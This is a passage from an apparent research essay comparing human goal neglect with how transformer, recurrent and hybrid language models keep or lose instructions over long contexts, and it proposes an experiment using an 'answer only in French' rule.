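These measures provide little evidence about memory for goals. In the N400 tests, Michaelov and colleagues gave the models only the earlier words of each sentence, so the models never had to retain anything through a long text.

A more direct experiment gave transformers a human-like memory limit. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers whose attention to earlier tokens weakened with distance. The training texts had 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by age five or twelve. When the decay affected even the most recent tokens, the models predicted text slightly worse than ordinary transformers. When the decay did not apply to the latest 5 to 10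 tokens, they predicted text slightly better, and their accuracy on a grammar test rose by 1.0 point with 10 million words of training text and 2.3 points with 100 million.

Yet the same models predicted human reading times worse, on both sets of reading data and with both amounts of training. Two earlier studies had found that a preference for recent words improved these predictions. Thamma and Heilbron point out that one study fitted the preference to the reading times and the other used a preference that varied between attention heads, but the disagreement is unresolved. Thamma and Heilbron's models also had no fixed-size state. Still, a more human-like memory limit evidently does not guarantee more human-like behaviour, even in reading, where the two seem closely connected.

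### Which designs could show true neglect

A purely recurrent model could show goal neglect while a rule is fading from its state. Suppose an ordinary question retrieves only 40% of what remains of the French rule, because it doesn't mention languages, while a direct question about the rule retrieves all of it. If the rule determines the output only when the retrieved strength is above 0.2, the model stops following the rule once its trace falls to 0.5 but can still state it until the trace falls to 0.2.

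With a constant gate of 0.999, the trace reaches 0.5 after about 690 tokens and 0.2 after about 1,610. Between those points, the model could state the rule but would not follow it, and after that it could do neither. With a gate of 0.9999, this stage would run from about 6,900 to 16,100 tokens. The numbers are invented, but any model that retrieves a rule more strongly when asked about it should have this stage.

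As long as the rule is in its context, a transformer can retrieve the complete wording when asked directly, so it can go on stating the rule and breaking it with no comparable endpoint. Kruthof's models stated the rule while breaking it over a short conversation.

Hybrids could have the most human-like division between knowing an instruction and following it. When researchers deleted Qwen3.5-9B's recurrent state and left only its cache, the model could usually name the required language but almost never used it, which is the pattern seen in goal neglect. Irie and Gershman liken hybrids to complementary learning systems, a theory in which the brain divides jobs between two memory systems because one couldn't do them all well. So far the failure has appeared only after this deletion, and it is not yet clear whether a long document could cause it in normal use.

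The test would need a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid trained on the same data. Each would read "answer only in French", then an English document, then an ordinary question. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researcher would ask which language the model is supposed to use. The model would show neglect if it named French in the copy but answered the ordinary question in English, then switched to French after the bare hint "remember your instructions". It would also have to answer in French when there is no document, to show that it can follow the instruction.

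The length of the document would then help identify the kind of failure. If the model neglects the rule only at intermediate lengths and can't name French at longer ones, its trace of the rule is probably fading. If it names French at every length but answers in English even after a short document, its failure is more like that of the people who ignored the plus sign from the first trial.
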